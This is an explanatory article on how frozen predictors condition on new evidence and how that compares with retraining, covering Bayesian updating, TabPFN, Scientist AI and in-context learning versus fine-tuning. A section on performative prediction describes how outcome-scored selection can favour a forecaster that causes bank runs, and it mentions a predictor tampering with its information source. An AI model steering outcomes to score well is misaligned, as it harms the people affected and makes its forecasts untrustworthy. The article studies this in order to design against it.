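# Conditioning a Frozen Predictor on New Evidence versus Retraining It

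## What is the difference between giving a predictor new evidence and retraining it?

In machine learning, a predictor is a program that takes in a question and returns a probability for each possible answer. Weather services and lenders use predictors, and a language model is a predictor of the next word in a text. Most modern predictors are neural networks, which compute their outputs using millions or billions of adjustable numbers called *weights*. During *training*, a program repeatedly runs the network on examples from a dataset, measures how far its outputs are from the recorded answers, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. After training, a user can send the network a *query*, which contains a question and any background the user supplies, and the network computes an answer from the query and the weights.

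A *frozen predictor* is a network whose weights stay fixed while it is in use. Because the world keeps changing after training stops, a user who wants current answers can put newer observations into the query, which is called *query-time conditioning*. A language model with a search tool works this way, since the search results arrive as part of its input. *Retraining* instead changes the weights by fitting them to a dataset that includes newer records. Some operators retrain once a year, while others update the weights continuously, after each new outcome or small batch, which is called *online learning*.

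In the ideal theory, giving a predictor new evidence and retraining it on that evidence produce the same answer. In practice, the two methods differ in accuracy, and retraining is the main source of a safety concern. A forecast can help cause the event it predicts, so training that scores predictors on such events may favour those whose forecasts cause events that improve their scores.

### Why an exact Bayesian gets the same answer either way

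The ideal theory is Bayesian probability. It begins with a set of possible explanations of the world and gives each a *prior*, its probability before any data come in. The *posterior* is its probability afterwards: the prior multiplied by how probable the explanation made the data, rescaled so that all the posteriors add up to one. To answer a question, a Bayesian does not pick the best explanation. She takes the answer that each explanation would give and averages them, counting each in proportion to its posterior. This average is the *posterior predictive*. With x for the query, y for the answer, D for the dataset and t for an explanation,

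P(y | x, D) = Σₜ P(y | x, t) · P(t | D).

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives a safety reason for averaging over explanations. If two explanations fit the data equally well and only one implies that an action is harmful, a predictor that settles on the other will be far too confident that the action is safe.

Now some new evidence e arrives. By the first method D stays as it was and e goes into the query, so the Bayesian computes

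P(y | x, e, D) = P(y, e | x, D) / P(e | x, D).

The second method adds the evidence e to the dataset D and leaves only x in the query. The Bayesian then wants the probability of y given x and the enlarged dataset, which is again P(y | x, e, D). Probability theory does not distinguish between evidence supplied in a query and evidence in the dataset.

Suppose that each Monday a forecaster gives the probability that a bank will see heavy withdrawals that week, and that every week has the same unknown chance of being heavy. Statisticians often describe uncertainty about such a chance with a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1. Its two parameters, a and b, work like running counts of heavy and calm weeks. Each heavy week adds one to a, and each calm week adds one to b. The probability that the next week is heavy is a/(a + b), which Wagenmakers, in *A Free Course Book on Bayesian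 Inference*, calls the beta prediction rule. The forecaster starts at Beta(2, 38), so the first forecast is 2/40, or 5%.

Ten weeks pass, and three are heavy. The frozen forecaster still stores Beta(2, 38), but its query now includes the ten-week record, so it predicts (2 + 3)/(40 + 10), or 10%. The retrained forecaster stores Beta(5, 45), so it predicts 5/50, also 10%, without the record in its query. The predictions differ only if someone forgets to attach the record to the frozen forecaster's query, in which case it goes back to 5% while the retrained one stays at 10%.

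The order of the evidence makes no difference either. *Balance and Sequentiality in Bayesian Analyses*, from the textbook *Bayes Rules!*, treats data from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments as if they had arrived over three days. On those days, 1 of 10, 17 of 20 and 8 of 10 participants delivered the most severe shock. The daily updates turn a Beta(1, 10) prior into a Beta(27, 24) posterior. Updating in reverse order, or once on all 40 participants, gives the same result. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) notes that for neural networks, too, updating in steps and updating all at once are the same computation when the posterior is exact.

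For conditioning to match retraining, the query has to contain all the information the dataset would have contained. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines a dataset so that each entry records both that a statement is true and that this was the statement somebody observed. Suppose the forecaster's only source is an analyst who reports every heavy week and never a calm one, and after ten weeks there are three reports. A query that lists only the three heavy weeks leads to Beta(5, 38), or about 11.6%. If the query also describes the analyst's habit, the forecaster can infer that the other seven weeks were calm, and the answer returns to 10%.

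Two methods can agree on a wrong answer. The *Bayes Rules!* chapter describes a researcher whose prior rules out any rate above 25%, so no amount of data will move the researcher's estimate past 25%, however the data arrive.

### Why real networks break the equality

No large neural network does this arithmetic exactly, because the sum over explanations has far too many terms. Developers instead train a network to approximate the result, as Bengio and colleagues describe in their 2025 proposal. The weights then hold a compressed and imperfect version of what the data imply. The network handles new evidence in the query using whatever it learned to do with its input, while the training program handles new evidence in the dataset by adjusting the weights. Both processes are imperfect, and there is no reason to expect their errors to match.

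Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, compare conditioning and retraining by how many bits the new data save a model when it predicts held-out answers. They prove that either method can fall short of the possible saving in two ways. Storage loss occurs when the model's memory of the data drops something relevant to the question. In a frozen model, that memory is a temporary internal state computed from the input, while in a retrained model it is the weights. Decoding loss is the gap between the model's actual prediction and the best prediction its memory would allow. Both losses are zero only when the model's prediction equals the true posterior predictive. Otherwise, the method whose prediction is closer to the posterior predictive saves more bits, by exactly the difference between the two methods' distances from it.

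Cases where a frozen model's conditioning is not exactly Bayesian are easy to find. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) describes a test that puts one piece of evidence at the first, fourth, seventh or tenth place in a list of ten and fills the other places with the same neutral padding in the same order. An exact Bayesian would report the same probability every time. In four of the models, the evidence moved the stated probability further when it came first. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) starts from a similar finding, that reordering a set of examples can change a language model's probabilities. Its interpretation seems right to me, that order effects refute exact Bayesian conditioning but leave open whether the predictions are good.

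(Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "That paper's reading seems right: order effects refute exact Bayesian conditioning, but they leave open whether the predictions are good ones.")

Larger and more capable language models appear to update on evidence in their input more consistently with Bayes' theorem, according to *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025).

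Retraining has its own version of the problem, at least when the old data are no longer available and the old posterior has to stand in for them. Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023), in *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*, trained a very small network on five simple classification tasks. It reached perfect test accuracy when trained on all five together, but it forgot the earlier tasks when they taught it one task at a time, using each posterior as the next prior. This happened even though they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most trusted sampling method for such networks. They attributed the forgetting to the summary of the posterior that they had to pass from one task to the next. A blog post from Harvard astronomers, *ab posteriori ad priori*, reports the same problem in a much simpler setting, where a statistical program gave results that depended on the order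 of the datasets because its users had approximated each posterior before passing it on.

Apart from approximation, the two differ in that only retraining needs a *training signal*, which here means whatever changes the weights or decides which trained model to keep. Training signals include losses, rewards, and the choice among checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. This distinction holds even though *Learning without training* (2025) shows that reading a context can give a network the same output as a certain change to its weights would. The hardware never carries out that change, so it leaves nothing behind for the next query, and no score decides whether to keep it.

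The training signal matters even when the task stays the same. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, compared two models with the same starting weights and training procedure. Both had to recommend one of three flights to a user over five rounds, learning after each round which flight the user preferred. One model was trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, the other on the user's true choices. On new users, the first matched the ideal assistant's recommendation 84% of the time and the second 69%, while the untuned model stayed near chance. So a training signal can change how a model uses later evidence, in addition to any facts it adds.

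### Influence through evidence and influence through selection

These differences matter for more than accuracy because many forecasts affect events. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. The broader term *outcome influence* covers any effect of a released prediction on the event it predicts or on later data. Such effects can feed back to the predictor by two routes.

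In the bank example, one of the three heavy weeks might have happened because depositors read the forecast and panicked. Had they not panicked, there would have been two heavy weeks in ten, the distribution would be Beta(4, 46), and the forecast would be 8% instead of 10%. This difference is *influence through evidence*, which occurs when an outcome that a prediction affected changes a later answer by appearing in the input or the data. It happens to both the frozen forecaster and the retrained one, but the frozen forecaster still uses the same rule to turn records into forecasts.

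*Influence through selection* occurs when weights or model versions are selected because of the effects of their published predictions. Suppose a supervisor tries two versions of the forecaster at two similar banks for a year and plans to keep the one with the smaller average squared error. Version A publishes 10% every week, and 10% of weeks have heavy withdrawals. Version B publishes 95% every week, which makes depositors panic, and 95% of weeks have heavy withdrawals. Both versions are perfectly calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as forecast. But A's average squared error is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, while B's is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, so the supervisor keeps B, the version that causes bank runs.

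Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, have a formula that shows where B's advantage comes from. Write D(A) for the data that the world produces while A is in use, and Risk(B, D(A)) for B's average error on those data. Then

Risk(B, D(B)) = Risk(B, D(A)) + [Risk(B, D(B)) − Risk(B, D(A))].

They call the first term learning and the bracket steering. On the weeks recorded under A, B's error is 0.8125. Steering subtracts 0.765, which leaves 0.0475. B forecasts the world as it was under A very badly, and it scores well only because its forecasts changed that world. This can happen even if B doesn't represent depositors or aim to cause a run. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves more generally that in some settings a predictor can be almost perfectly calibrated and still score about as badly as any predictor could,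 because others do better by steering.

Retraining does not always involve selection of this kind. If the supervisor had scored both versions on the same weeks, those recorded under A, A would have won by 0.09 to 0.81. Past outcomes would still have shaped the choice, but neither version could have gained from the effects of its own release. Freezing the weights does not necessarily prevent this kind of selection. Even if A and B were both frozen all year, the supervisor's choice between them would still be a training signal.

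This distinction is central to Scientist AI, a design for a highly capable predictor without goals of its own, from a group led by the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset to approximate the posterior predictive, and ordinary code around it decides which answers to release. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the organisation developing the design, warns that rewarding accuracy on events the predictor's answers can affect could produce a predictor that makes its own forecasts come true. It gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who wants to forecast the World Cup correctly, so he predicts a Brazilian defeat and then throws the game. The design therefore requires *consequence-invariant training*, which never favours a predictor for the effects of releasing its answers, though the predictor may still forecast those effects when asked.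 In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe this as "prediction of consequences versus selection for consequences". They allow later outcomes into training only as ordinary records in a larger dataset, for a later run.

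## How can a network with fixed weights use evidence it has never seen?

When a frozen forecaster receives a bank's ten-week record, nothing in its weights refers to that bank. It can still give a sensible forecast if it learned during training how to turn any record of this kind into a forecast. Statisticians call this *amortised inference*, because most of the computation is done once, during training, and reused for all later queries. Most older methods start again with each new dataset. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), for example, approximates a posterior by drawing thousands of sample explanations, each a small change to the one before, and the user has to repeat the whole run whenever the data change.

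### Training on simulated worlds

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, gave a simple recipe for amortised inference. It requires only a program that can draw imaginary worlds from the prior and simulate data from them. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a world t from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset from that world and hide the answer to one of its entries. The other entries are the evidence D, and the hidden entry consists of a query x and its answer y.
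3. Give the network D and x, and read off the probability q(y | x, D) that it assigns to the true answer.
4. Adjust the weights slightly to raise that probability.

After training, the weights stay fixed. The user gives the network a real dataset in place of a simulated one, and a single *forward pass*, or run from input to output, returns the probabilities.

The loss that training reduces is

L = −E[log q(y | x, D)],

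where E is the average over all the simulations. The logarithm makes the loss large whenever the network gave a low probability to what actually happened.

To see why the posterior predictive minimises this loss, group together all the simulations that produced the same D and x. The network receives the same input throughout a group, so it has to give one answer for the whole group, even though different worlds lie behind it. The program drew those worlds at their prior rates, and each world produced D as often as its likelihood implies. The worlds in the group therefore occur in proportion to prior times likelihood, which means in proportion to their posteriors. It follows that the true answers in the group occur with frequencies p(y | x, D), the posterior predictive. The group's average loss is

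−Σ p(y | x, D) log q(y | x, D) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q),

with the sum running over the possible answers. The entropy H(p) measures how uncertain the answer is given the evidence, and no change to the network can reduce it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ q) measures how far the network's probabilities are from the right ones. It is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the network gives the posterior predictive in every group. Müller and colleagues prove this on the condition that some setting of the weights can represent p exactly. The network never has to compute a posterior over worlds along the way.

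In the bank example, a world is a single number, the weekly chance of heavy withdrawals, and the prior is Beta(2, 38). Suppose a program draws a million such chances, simulates eleven weeks for each, and hides the eleventh from the network. About 18,650 of these simulated banks have exactly three heavy weeks in the first ten, and in about 1,865 of them, or one in ten, the eleventh week is also heavy. If the network predicts 30% for these banks, the raw frequency, its average loss on the group is 0.441. If it predicts 5% regardless of the record, the loss is 0.346. Predicting 10% gives the lowest possible loss, 0.325. Training therefore pushes the network towards the same 10% that the Beta rule gives, even though the network is not given the rule.

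In the same simulation, the trained network may forecast poorly after records that are rare in training. Fewer than one imaginary bank in a million has eight heavy weeks in ten. The exact forecast after such a record is 20%, but the network may be far off because an error on so rare a record hardly changes the average loss. In realistic problems, almost no dataset comes up twice in training, so the network always has to generalise from similar ones.

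### From neural processes to TabPFN

Before Müller and colleagues described this method, researchers were already training networks on many small datasets so that the networks could handle a new one. *Conditional Neural Processes* (2018) introduced one such design, which *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) presents in three stages. A small network turns each example in the evidence into a list of numbers. The model combines these lists into a single summary. Another network then takes the summary and a new input and returns a prediction. New evidence changes the summary but not the weights of either network.

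In *Neural Processes*, Garnelo, Schwarz and colleagues (2018) wanted to combine the speed of neural networks with the strengths of Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole functions, such as all the curves that might describe house prices across a city. It updates exactly by the rules of probability, but the calculation becomes slow as data accumulate. Their model, a latent neural process, computes a distribution over summaries of the evidence and draws one at random, whereas a conditional neural process always computes the same summary from the same evidence (*Transformer Neural Processes*, 2024).

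Neither version performs exact Bayesian inference. *On the Conditioning Consistency Gap in Conditional Neural Processes* (2026) notes that the original papers already acknowledged that the predictions only approximately meet the conditions for belonging to one coherent probability model. In the bank example, an exact Bayesian who has seen three heavy weeks in ten gives a 10% chance that week twelve will be heavy. A heavy eleventh week would raise her forecast to 6/51, about 11.8%, and a calm one would lower it to 5/51, about 9.8%. Coherence requires the average of those two forecasts, weighted by the chances of a heavy and a calm eleventh week, to equal her original 10%, and it does. A network computes all three forecasts separately, so its weighted average may not match its original forecast unless training has made all three exact.

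Müller and colleagues called their design the *prior-data fitted network*. It differs from the earlier work mainly in its training data, which all come from an explicit prior, so the researchers know which Bayesian answer the network should approximate. They also used a transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. Its layers of *attention* update each item of the input with a weighted sum of information from other items. Müller and colleagues left out the markers that give language models the position of each word, so the order of the examples cannot affect the answer, as researchers have found it can in language models.

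The network's average forecasts and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact solution where one exists. On a harder version of the problem with no exact solution, the network ran more than 200 times faster than a common quick approximation and 1,000 to 8,000 times faster than NUTS, a leading form of MCMC.

The best-known descendants are the TabPFN models, which now come from Prior Labs. They make predictions from tables. Each row is a past case, such as a loan, and the model fills in a missing column for new rows, such as whether the borrower will repay. According to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), the first version could handle 1,000 rows and the second 10,000. Prior Labs raised the limit to 50,000 rows in *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) and to a million in *TabPFN-3* (2026). Its *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026) describes a version that takes a million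 rows with up to 6,000 columns and leads the 89 methods on TabArena, a standard benchmark for tables. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) reports similar success for networks of this type on time series and on databases with several linked tables.

Most of the work in building such a model goes into the simulator. To make one training table for TabPFN-3, the program picks a number of rows and columns and draws a random diagram of causes and effects with no loops. It fills the variables that have no causes with random noise, then computes each remaining variable from its causes using randomly chosen functions. Finally, it selects some variables as columns and another as the one to predict. Some simulations develop over time, and some test the network on rows unlike those in its evidence, because users often have to predict under such conditions. The simulator may not cover enough of the changes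 that happen in the real world.

Prior Labs trained TabPFN-3 only on simulated tables, totaling more than eight trillion tokens (units of network input). Real data can still affect the weights through the developers, so a model trained only on simulations is not necessarily independent of real results. When models of this kind did badly on new benchmarks with very wide tables and cases from unfamiliar groups, such as a new hospital, Prior Labs adjusted the simulator for TabPFN-3.5 to produce more realistic tables of both sorts. The benchmark tables were recorded beforehand, so this feedback did not reward the model for changing any outcome.

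### A network that also chooses what to observe

The networks above work with whatever evidence the user supplies. *ALINE* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a transformer that also selects what to observe next. Its inference part estimates unknown quantities from the data so far, and its policy selects the next measurement. A bank regulator with time for only five phone calls could use such a system to choose which branches to call and to update the forecast after each call.

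Training again takes place in simulated worlds. The policy chooses a measurement, the simulator returns a result, and this repeats for a fixed number of rounds. Because the true value of the target quantity is available in the simulation, the training program can compute how much each new result raised the log-probability that the inference part gives to that value. This increase is the policy's reward. At run time the user can name a different target, such as one parameter or the answers to a class of future questions, and the policy will choose measurements to suit it.

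The policy's training depends on how good the inference part is, because inaccurate inference gives the policy a poor measure of what is informative. Huang and colleagues prove that their objective never exceeds the true expected information gain, and that it falls short by the average KL divergence between the exact answer and the network's approximation.

ALINE shows that a system with fixed weights can still take actions in order to learn. Both of its parts are frozen in use, and no real-world results were used to select them. Bengio and colleagues considered this kind of use in their 2025 proposal for Scientist AI, warning that a system designing real experiments might tamper with the source of its information. They suggest excluding experiments that involve such tampering from those it may consider.

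### The inference machine and the Explainer

TabPFN starts from a very broad prior and gets all its facts about the case at hand from the query. A predictor that answers questions on any subject cannot receive all of science in every query, so the Scientist AI design builds most of the evidence into training. In the 2025 version, a neural network called the *world model* learns to generate causal theories in proportion to their posterior probability given the fixed dataset D. A theory consists of some variables and the causal links between them. The developers then simulate data from the sampled theories and train a second network, the *inference machine*, on that data.

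This is close to the method of Müller and colleagues, except that the worlds come from the posterior P(t | D) instead of the prior. By the same argument as before, the ideal inference machine gives P(y | x, D), and users can still put newer observations into the query.

Bengio and colleagues separate the two networks because it is often much easier to state how something works than to figure out what follows from it. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large network, and AlphaGo became superhuman by training on games simulated from the rules. They argue that, similarly, real data are needed only to identify the right theories. The developers can then simulate as many examples for the inference machine as their computers allow.

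The weak point is the search for theories. The training method can score any theory the world model generates, but it cannot determine whether a better one exists. Bengio and colleagues compare the task to finding every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. If the world model misses a good theory, the inference machine will not train on data from that theory, and its answers may be overconfident as a result. Bengio and colleagues propose giving the world model all existing scientific theories as candidates, so that it would at least not miss those. As of 2025, researchers had tried these methods only on short theories in narrow domains.

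The world model may also have to rely on the inference machine to judge how well a theory fits the data, and the inference machine will tend to underrate theories whose consequences are hard to compute. Bengio and colleagues see this as a reason why the system would favour chemistry over quantum physics for explaining large molecules, even though quantum physics is more accurate in principle. The resulting posterior favours theories that the system can use, which is sensible for prediction but departs from the exact Bayesian posterior.

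The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues describes a single network, the *Predictor*, with a helper called the *Explainer*. The Predictor can answer a question directly, in one forward pass. Alternatively, the Explainer proposes *latent statements*, which are statements that bear on the question but whose truth nobody has observed. The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is, draws truth values at those rates, and answers the question under each draw. The system returns the average:

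Q(y | x) ≈ (1/K) Σₖ Q(y | x, zₖ), with each zₖ drawn from Q(z | x).

Here K is the number of draws and zₖ is the set of truth values in the k-th draw. Suppose the question is whether the bank will have heavy withdrawals this week, and the Explainer proposes the statement "a rival bank is about to fail". The Predictor gives this statement a 20% chance of being true, and gives heavy withdrawals a 30% chance if it is true and a 5% chance if it is false. The average is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 10%. With 100 random draws, the estimate would typically be off by about one percentage point.

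If the Predictor were perfectly coherent, this averaging step would not change its answer, because probability theory guarantees the same average whichever statement the Explainer proposes, even an irrelevant one about the colour of the bank's logo. The averaging helps because a real Predictor may judge the narrower questions better than the original one, much as a proof sketch makes it easier to judge whether a theorem is true. But when the Predictor's probabilities are inconsistent, the choice of statements can also change the answer. Bengio and colleagues call the Explainer a device for computational efficiency and not an independent source of truth, but that description is exactly right only when the Predictor is coherent.

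The Explainer is also used during training. When the dataset records that an analyst reported a heavy week, the Explainer must include the statement that the week really was heavy. The Predictor must then estimate the probability of that statement to account for the report, so training can adjust its estimates of facts that appear in the data only as somebody's claims. The 2026 paper specifies what the training has to achieve but does not report results from a trained system.

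### What an update and a question cost

In its basic form, a network like TabPFN processes the entire dataset again for every batch of questions. TabPFN-3 can avoid this by storing and reusing the intermediate results it computes from the dataset. This *cache* takes up about seven gigabytes for a million rows, and by default the model averages eight runs, each with its own cache. The cache is computed from the evidence and kept separate from the weights, so the user can delete it without changing the original network.

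A cache makes answering questions faster but does little to speed up updates. The rows of the dataset attend to one another, so an additional row can change what the network stores for all the others, and an exact update requires rebuilding the cache. For very large datasets, the rebuilding time grows with the square of the number of rows. The table below compares Prior Labs' timings for a single run of TabPFN-3 on a high-end H100 chip with figures for other methods. The retraining figure comes from the tuned decision-tree models that the company compared with TabPFN-3.

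| Method | When new evidence arrives | For each question |
|---|---|---|
| Beta rule | Add one to a count | One division |
| MCMC | Repeat the whole run | Average over the samples |
| Retraining tuned decision trees | Up to 8 hours | Less than a millisecond |
| TabPFN-3 with a million rows | About 107 seconds to rebuild the cache | 0.1 to 3 milliseconds, in batches of 100 |
| Scientist AI with the Explainer | Add the evidence to the query | Several network calls for every draw |

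The amortised methods also require a lot of computation up front to train the network. This is worthwhile when many users have many different datasets, or when the evidence changes often. A lender that updates its data once a year and then scores millions of applications may do better with a conventional model.

Conditioning and retraining can be combined. Prior Labs offers a tool that trains a small network or a set of decision trees to imitate TabPFN-3's answers for one dataset. The small model runs in under a millisecond on an ordinary processor, but it can't condition on new evidence at query time, so the user has to train a new one after each update.

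### Learning inside a forward pass

A network with fixed weights can still learn, in the ordinary sense that it does better after receiving examples. *α-PFN* (2026) states that a prior-data fitted network runs no gradient descent when it answers, but does learn from the new data during the forward pass. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes a set of numbers in the direction that reduces the error. A line of research beginning with von Oswald and colleagues in 2022 suggests that this learning may still resemble training, because a transformer's layers can carry out something like gradient descent on the examples in its input.

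*Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (Kang, Lee and Cheng, 2026) summarises the early results. Von Oswald's group and others showed that transformers are expressive enough to run gradient descent for linear regression, the task of fitting a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. Later papers proved that a single-layer transformer with the best possible weights for this task performs exactly one step of a form of gradient descent.

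These results concerned single best guesses. Kang, Lee and Cheng extended them to the full posterior predictive of a Gaussian process. In their construction, the transformer holds a current guess u(x) for every point x, starting at zero, and each layer replaces it with

(1 − ησ²) · u(x) + η · Σᵢ κ(xᵢ, x) · (yᵢ − u(xᵢ)).

In this formula, yᵢ is the value observed at the point xᵢ, κ measures how similar two points are, σ² is the variance of the observation noise, and η is the step size. Each layer compares the current guesses with the observed values and shifts the guess at x according to the errors at similar points. This shift is a weighted sum over the examples, which is what attention computes. The same layers calculate the variance of the answer in parallel, and a small network at the end converts the mean and variance into probabilities.

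Suppose the only observation has a value of 1, the user asks about the same point, and the similarity and the noise variance are both 1. The exact Bayesian forecast is 0.5, halfway between the observation and the prior mean of zero. With a step size of 0.4, the first three layers give 0.4, 0.48 and 0.496. Every layer cuts the error to a fifth of its previous value. The layers change only the guesses, which are temporary values inside the network, and leave the weights as they were.

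If this is how such networks work, their depth limits how much they can learn from one query, because each layer provides one step. Kang and colleagues prove that larger datasets are harder for a network of a given depth and that more layers help. This fits the history of TabPFN, whose second version had 12 layers, while TabPFN-2.5 and TabPFN-3 have 18 or 24 and handle far more rows.

Kang and colleagues chose the weights by hand to show that a transformer can run this procedure, so their proof does not establish that training finds those weights. When they trained transformers, the errors fell with depth as the theory predicts. That is encouraging, but many other procedures would also improve with more layers. The theory also covers only Gaussian process regression, which is very different from what a language model does when it reads the news and answers a question about it.

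## How accurate is conditioning compared with retraining on the same information?

Researchers compare the two methods by giving a model the same new information, once in its input and once as training data, and then asking it the same questions. For language models, query-time conditioning is called *in-context learning*, and the retraining is usually *fine-tuning*, a short extra round of training on a small dataset. Conditioning is usually more accurate when the new information is a handful of facts, sometimes by a very wide margin. Retraining is more accurate when there is much more data than the input can hold, and developers can also improve it by expanding a small dataset into a larger one before training.

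### New facts in the input and in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented facts, which it could not have learned beforehand. One dataset described fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For some of them, the name always came before the description. The researchers then gave the model the description and compared the probabilities it assigned to four possible names. With the whole dataset in its input, the model ranked the correct name highest almost every time. After fine-tuning on the same 3,600 examples, it almost never did, although random guessing would have scored 25%.

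The model scored below chance because the dataset also contained celebrities whose descriptions sometimes came before their names. Fine-tuning had taught the model to produce those names after a description, and it chose them whatever the question was. The low score therefore means only that the model could not use what it had learned in the opposite direction, not that fine-tuning had taught it nothing.

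The gap was smaller when the facts formed a connected body of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues took a hierarchy of 110 real categories of animals and objects and replaced the words with nonsense, so that "dogs are mammals" became "gruds are abmes". They wrote 2,200 short articles in this vocabulary. Conditioning was still better than fine-tuning at reversing and combining facts, even though on the largest datasets the model received only an eighth of the documents, because long inputs made it less accurate. But fine-tuning got some reversals right, perhaps because other facts in the articles implied the same answer. When the articles gave only one fact about a category, conditioning barely helped.

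Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, used material closer to what a forecaster would read. They wrote 75 invented but plausible news items, each with five multiple-choice questions about its consequences. One item announced that mathematicians had defined the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and a question asked for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. The researchers tested six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The two smallest struggled even with the news in their input. The four larger ones answered well when the news was in their input but poorly after fine-tuning on it.

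Both experiments measure how well a model uses a fact it has been given, which is only part of staying current. The researchers supplied the relevant text, so the models did not have to find it among thousands of other reports or decide between conflicting reports.

### Getting more out of a small dataset

In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) calls fine-tuning on small, specialised collections of text highly data-inefficient. The usual remedy is to have a language model write more training text based on the original. Lampinen and colleagues put the documents in the model's input, asked it to rephrase them, reverse their statements and draw conclusions from several documents at once, and added the results to the training data. On the celebrity reversals, fine-tuning on this larger dataset did about as well as conditioning, and on the nonsense categories it did better in many cases.

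Park and colleagues had the most success with a method called Self-QA. The model writes questions about a news item and answers them in a separate conversation with the item in its input. They then fine-tune the model on the questions and answers, without the item. For the larger models, this almost closed the gap between fine-tuning and conditioning in mathematics and coding, but a larger gap remained for news about discoveries, records and world events.

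The extra text contains conclusions that the model could already draw when the facts were in its input, not new facts about the world. Conditioning does the reasoning in advance, and retraining stores the results. This approach takes a lot of computation. Park and colleagues generated 1,024 conversations for each news item, though most items were only a sentence long.

The format of the training text matters too. When Park and colleagues put the news item in front of each question and answer, the model learned almost nothing from fine-tuning. Their explanation is that the model could already predict the answer from the news in its input, so the loss was low and training changed the weights very little. Ordinary documents may cause the same problem. A textbook, for example, often states a definition and then applies it a few pages later.

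Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at conditioning. In most of Park and colleagues' training runs, accuracy with the news in the input fell for a while as the model learned to answer without it, though longer training often reversed the drop. *Contrast Matters* (2026) reports that fine-tuning often weakens in-context learning more generally. Including examples in the input during fine-tuning does not necessarily prevent this. Models fine-tuned with random examples later gained little from a closely related one, while those fine-tuned only with closely related examples learned to copy answers from the input whether or not they were relevant. An operator who retrains a model every few months and conditions it on news in between should therefore check that each round of retraining has not made the model worse at using the news.

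### When there is more data

For tables, the usual alternative to conditioning is to train a new model from scratch on each dataset. Chlon and Huang gave TabPFN 128 labelled rows from each of two public tables, one of speech sounds and one of emails, and trained the popular decision-tree program XGBoost on the same rows. They scored each prediction by its logarithmic loss, which networks like TabPFN minimise in training. They measured the loss in bits, so a prediction that gives the correct label a probability of 50% has a loss of one bit.

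TabPFN averaged 0.61 bits on the speech sounds and XGBoost 0.81, equivalent to always giving the right answer a probability of 66% and 57% respectively. On the emails, they averaged 0.33 and 0.56 bits. TabPFN was ahead in all three repetitions on both tables. On the speech sounds, however, XGBoost picked the right label slightly more often, so TabPFN's advantage there came from better probabilities. Those matter more to a forecaster, but a user who only wants labels might choose XGBoost. The test rows came from the same tables as the evidence, so this tested learning from little data, not keeping up with a changing world.

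Retraining did better in a similar comparison on predicting the air pressure around aircraft wings. Chlon and Huang used a simple in-context method that predicts the pressure on a new wing section from known designs, giving more weight to similar ones. With 128 known designs, it averaged 3.65 bits per pressure value, while a small neural network trained on the same designs averaged 2.34 (lower is better). With only 32 designs, the in-context method did better in two of three repetitions. Because this method is much simpler than TabPFN, the result with 128 designs doesn't show that a large pretrained network would also have done worse than retraining.

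A cleaner test used one small transformer for both methods. Chlon and Huang had trained it to fit linear relationships from examples in its input, which they restricted to the 8 or 16 most recent examples. When the input could hold all the examples, conditioning was better by 2.7 to 7.0 bits on a test of 16 new examples, and every fine-tuning schedule they tried on practice tasks made the model worse. With more examples, conditioning stopped improving because the older ones no longer fitted in the input, while fine-tuning kept improving. Fine-tuning overtook the 8-example input at 128 examples and the 16-example input at 256, in both cases about sixteen times as many as the input could hold. With 1,024 examples, fine-tuning saved 10.7 bits, close to the theoretical maximum of 11.5.

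Fine-tuning can be more accurate than conditioning even when the new information fits in the model's input. Chlon and Huang found that the old language model GPT-2 predicted new passages of Shakespeare better after fine-tuning on other short passages than with those passages in its input. The advantage was 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token, so the fine-tuned model gave each true token roughly 27% to 46% more probability. Chlon and Huang attribute the gap to GPT-2's general expectations about the text, which conditioning failed to correct. Fine-tuning may therefore be the better way to teach a weak model the general character of some data, even if it is a poor way to teach a single fact.

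### Whether conditioned answers behave like Bayesian updates

Besides showing order effects, conditioned answers can depart from Bayesian updating in how they respond to more evidence, which should help on average. Chlon and Huang tested this with a network that estimates an object's shape from points measured on its surface, scoring its predictions at places where a chair had a distinctive local feature. Given 300 points from elsewhere on the chair, the network had an average loss of 4.99 bits per location. Adding eight patches of points that all missed the feature raised the loss to 9.06 bits, whereas a single patch that covered it would have lowered the loss to 0.046 bits.

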